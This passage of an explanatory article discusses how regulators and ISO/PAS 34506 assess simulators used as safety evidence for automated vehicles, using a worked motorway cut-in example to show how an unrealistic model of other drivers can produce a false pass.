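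These two complaints are consistent because the draft was detailed about what to document and who should do the work, but did not specify how closely the simulation must match reality. London suggests that the regulators avoided setting a threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends so much on how its users configure it.

### A simulated motorway cut-in as evidence

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its car copes with cut-ins. The ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car doing 22 m/s moves in 20 m ahead. The software starts braking after 0.5 s, at 4 m/s². If the other car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by

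8 × 0.5 + 8² / (2 × 4) = 12 m

The smallest gap is 8 m, so the ego vehicle passes. To use this pass in a safety case, the manufacturer might document the following:

| What to document | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Where the simulation applies | Straight, dry motorway; cut-ins 15 to 60 m ahead; closing speeds up to 10 m/s |
| Assumptions | The other driver keeps a steady speed after cutting in |
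| Limitations | No spray, low sun or motorcycles |
| Sources of uncertainty | The real car may start braking 0.2 s later and brake 10% less strongly |
| Numerical error | Halving the simulator's time step changes the smallest gap by 0.1 m |
| Validation | Smallest gaps in 20 track runs and in simulations of the same runs |
| Differences from reality | The real car came about 1 m closer because its brakes built up pressure more slowly |
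| Staff and versions | Who built and ran the simulation, their qualifications and the software versions |

The uncertainties in the table would reduce the smallest gap from 8 m to about 5.5 m, which would still pass. A cut-in 8 m ahead would be outside the range the track runs covered. Earlier UN guidelines recommend that manufacturers justify any extension beyond that range, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note.

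The assumption about the other driver matters much more than any of these errors. Suppose that driver moves in and immediately slows at 2 m/s² because of a queue ahead. By the time the ego vehicle starts braking, the gap has shrunk by 4.25 m and the closing speed has risen to 9 m/s. The ego vehicle then slows only 2 m/s² faster than the car in front, so it would need another

9² / (2 × 2) = 20.25 m

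The total is 24.5 m, but only 20 m was available. Software that responded by braking harder could still avoid the collision, but a simulation in which the other driver never slows down cannot show whether the software would do so. The manufacturer could fill in every row of the table honestly and still miss this crash.

### The three levels of ISO/PAS 34506

ISO/PAS 34506:2026 gives manufacturers and authorities a common way to assess a *virtual test environment*, meaning the whole simulator as the tester uses it. ISO published it on 7 October 2026 as a Publicly Available Specification, which it can issue faster than a full international standard. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes the specification as the first international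 qualification scheme of its kind and lists three levels.

The first level is the *performance* of the environment. For the cut-in, an assessor would check how closely the simulated gaps and braking matched those on the track. The second is the *process of development*, where the evidence would include how engineers tested the simulator's code and whether they repeated the comparison with the track after changing it. The third is *usage*, or how the tester applies the simulator. Even an accurate, carefully built simulator can give a worthless result if someone uses it for cut-ins on ice when its tyre model covers only dry roads.

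The specification is voluntary. A manufacturer could submit the results of an ISO assessment as part of its evidence under Regulation No. 185, but to gain approval it would still have to meet the regulation's own requirements on simulation and make the rest of the safety case. ISO (2026) covers open-loop and closed-loop testing, but not the validation of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics. It also does not cover the performance of the driving system, so a simulator's qualification is not evidence that the car is safe.

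### Whether the rules cover how simulated road users react

The duty to state assumptions and limitations should cover simulated drivers as well as simulated brakes. A manufacturer that uses log replay, for example, should declare that the other vehicles cannot respond to the ego vehicle. But the rule sets no minimum accuracy for any part of a simulation, including how road users react. Neither London's summary nor the Alliance's detailed objections mention a separate test of how simulated road users respond when the ego vehicle does something unexpected.

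ISO's scheme probably leaves a similar gap. It excludes the validation of individual models, which appears to include traffic models, although the examples ISO gives are sensors and vehicle dynamics. A closed-loop assessment of the whole simulator could still expose simulated drivers who react unrealistically, but only if the assessor compares their reactions with those of real people. Comparing the ego vehicle's simulated braking with its braking on a track, where a professional driver performs a scripted cut-in, would not test those reactions.

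Manufacturers and their suppliers may put most of their effort into what they can measure. London divides the evidence for rFpro's simulator into the environment, the scene and the sensors. The scene includes vehicles and pedestrians, and the evidence about them concerns their materials and how they reflect light. rFpro has checked its lighting, fog and camera models against theory or experiments. This evidence helps to show that the car would detect a pedestrian, but it doesn't cover how the pedestrian behaves.

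Regulators could ask for more. The French research project PRISSMA lists traffic generation as a component to verify and validate separately, alongside sensors and vehicle dynamics. For the cut-in, a manufacturer could compare simulated drivers with recordings of many real drivers. The comparison could include how often drivers slow down after cutting in and how the driver behind the ego vehicle responds when the ego vehicle brakes. Reactivity tests such as ReactSim-Bench could add cases in which the ego vehicle behaves differently than it did in the recording.

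### Judging a simulator by its intended use

The best argument for the regulators' approach is that no single accuracy threshold would suit every test. An error of 1 m in the smallest gap can change the result if the car passes with half a metre to spare, but not if it passes with 8 m. A simulator with crude graphics may be adequate for testing a planner that receives only the positions of other vehicles.

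Lambertenghi and colleagues cite Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. Its virtual-testing protocol allows the simulated car to perceive its surroundings perfectly, within a specified procedure that also includes physical checks. Perfect perception is reasonable for the limited assessment that the protocol supports, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of whether the car notices pedestrians at night. They add that agreement between simulation and reality is only part of the evidence, because the choice of scenarios and the definition of a pass also affect what a test can prove.

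The same reasoning applies to traffic. The cut-in simulation with a steady driver can find a fault, but it is weak evidence that the car handles cut-ins as well as a careful human.

### Why good documentation may not be enough

Judging a simulator by its use requires a competent assessor. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides that its vehicle is safe. This risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA usually intervenes only after the vehicles are on the road. Where an authority must approve the vehicle first, an assessor will at least read the safety case, but one who checks only that the documents are complete could still accept the cut-in test with the unrealistic driver.

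The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess these systems across the full range of real situations. That concern is fair, but it also gives reason to doubt that an authority can judge a manufacturer's simulation from documents. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* calls for less reliance on declarations and more evidence that others can verify. It also points out that existing methods, including the EU's, assess each model separately, although an error may appear only when several models run together. ISO's scheme, published four months later, covers the whole simulator, which addresses part of this problem.

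Confirmatory tests are the most direct check on whether a simulated result is right. Their strength depends partly on guidance that regulators are still working on, with a vote expected in March 2027. *ADS* (2026), from the engineering association SAE, proposes that these tests verify that the manufacturer's own testing is "accurate", replacing the earlier word "trustworthy". The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposes letting an assessor also run confirmatory tests in simulation, within the simulator's capabilities. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the same unrealistic drivers will produce the same false pass. Physical tests would be more convincing, but an assessor can run only a few.

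Documentation is still valuable when a verdict turns out to be wrong. London notes that after an incident an authority could search the records for the error. If a car hit a vehicle that had cut in and then slowed down, the stated assumption of a steady speed would be an obvious place to start. This helps prevent further crashes, but only after one has happened.

Regulators are already discussing changes. In October 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them, and the European Commission listed testing issues for the next phase of work. A separate group is considering simulation as an alternative to physical tests in other vehicle regulations. That group still has to agree on credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). A safety margin would give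 the cut-in test a clearer pass mark. If the simulator's known errors could reduce the gap by 2.5 m, the car would have to pass with more than 2.5 m to spare. But the margin would also have to include uncertainty about the other driver, which in this example is larger than all the rest.

Wayve, a British developer of driving software, contributed to ISO/PAS 34506. Daniel Quirke, who leads its policy work on autonomous vehicles, welcomed the specification and hoped that it would develop "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". His published comment does not name these advances, but they probably include neural simulators and learned traffic models, which are harder to document than older methods. An engineer can see from the IDM formula that a simulated car does not respond to traffic in the next lane. Because the limits of a neural network cannot be read from its millions of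 parameters, a manufacturer would have to find them by experiment, and repeat the experiments whenever it retrained the network.
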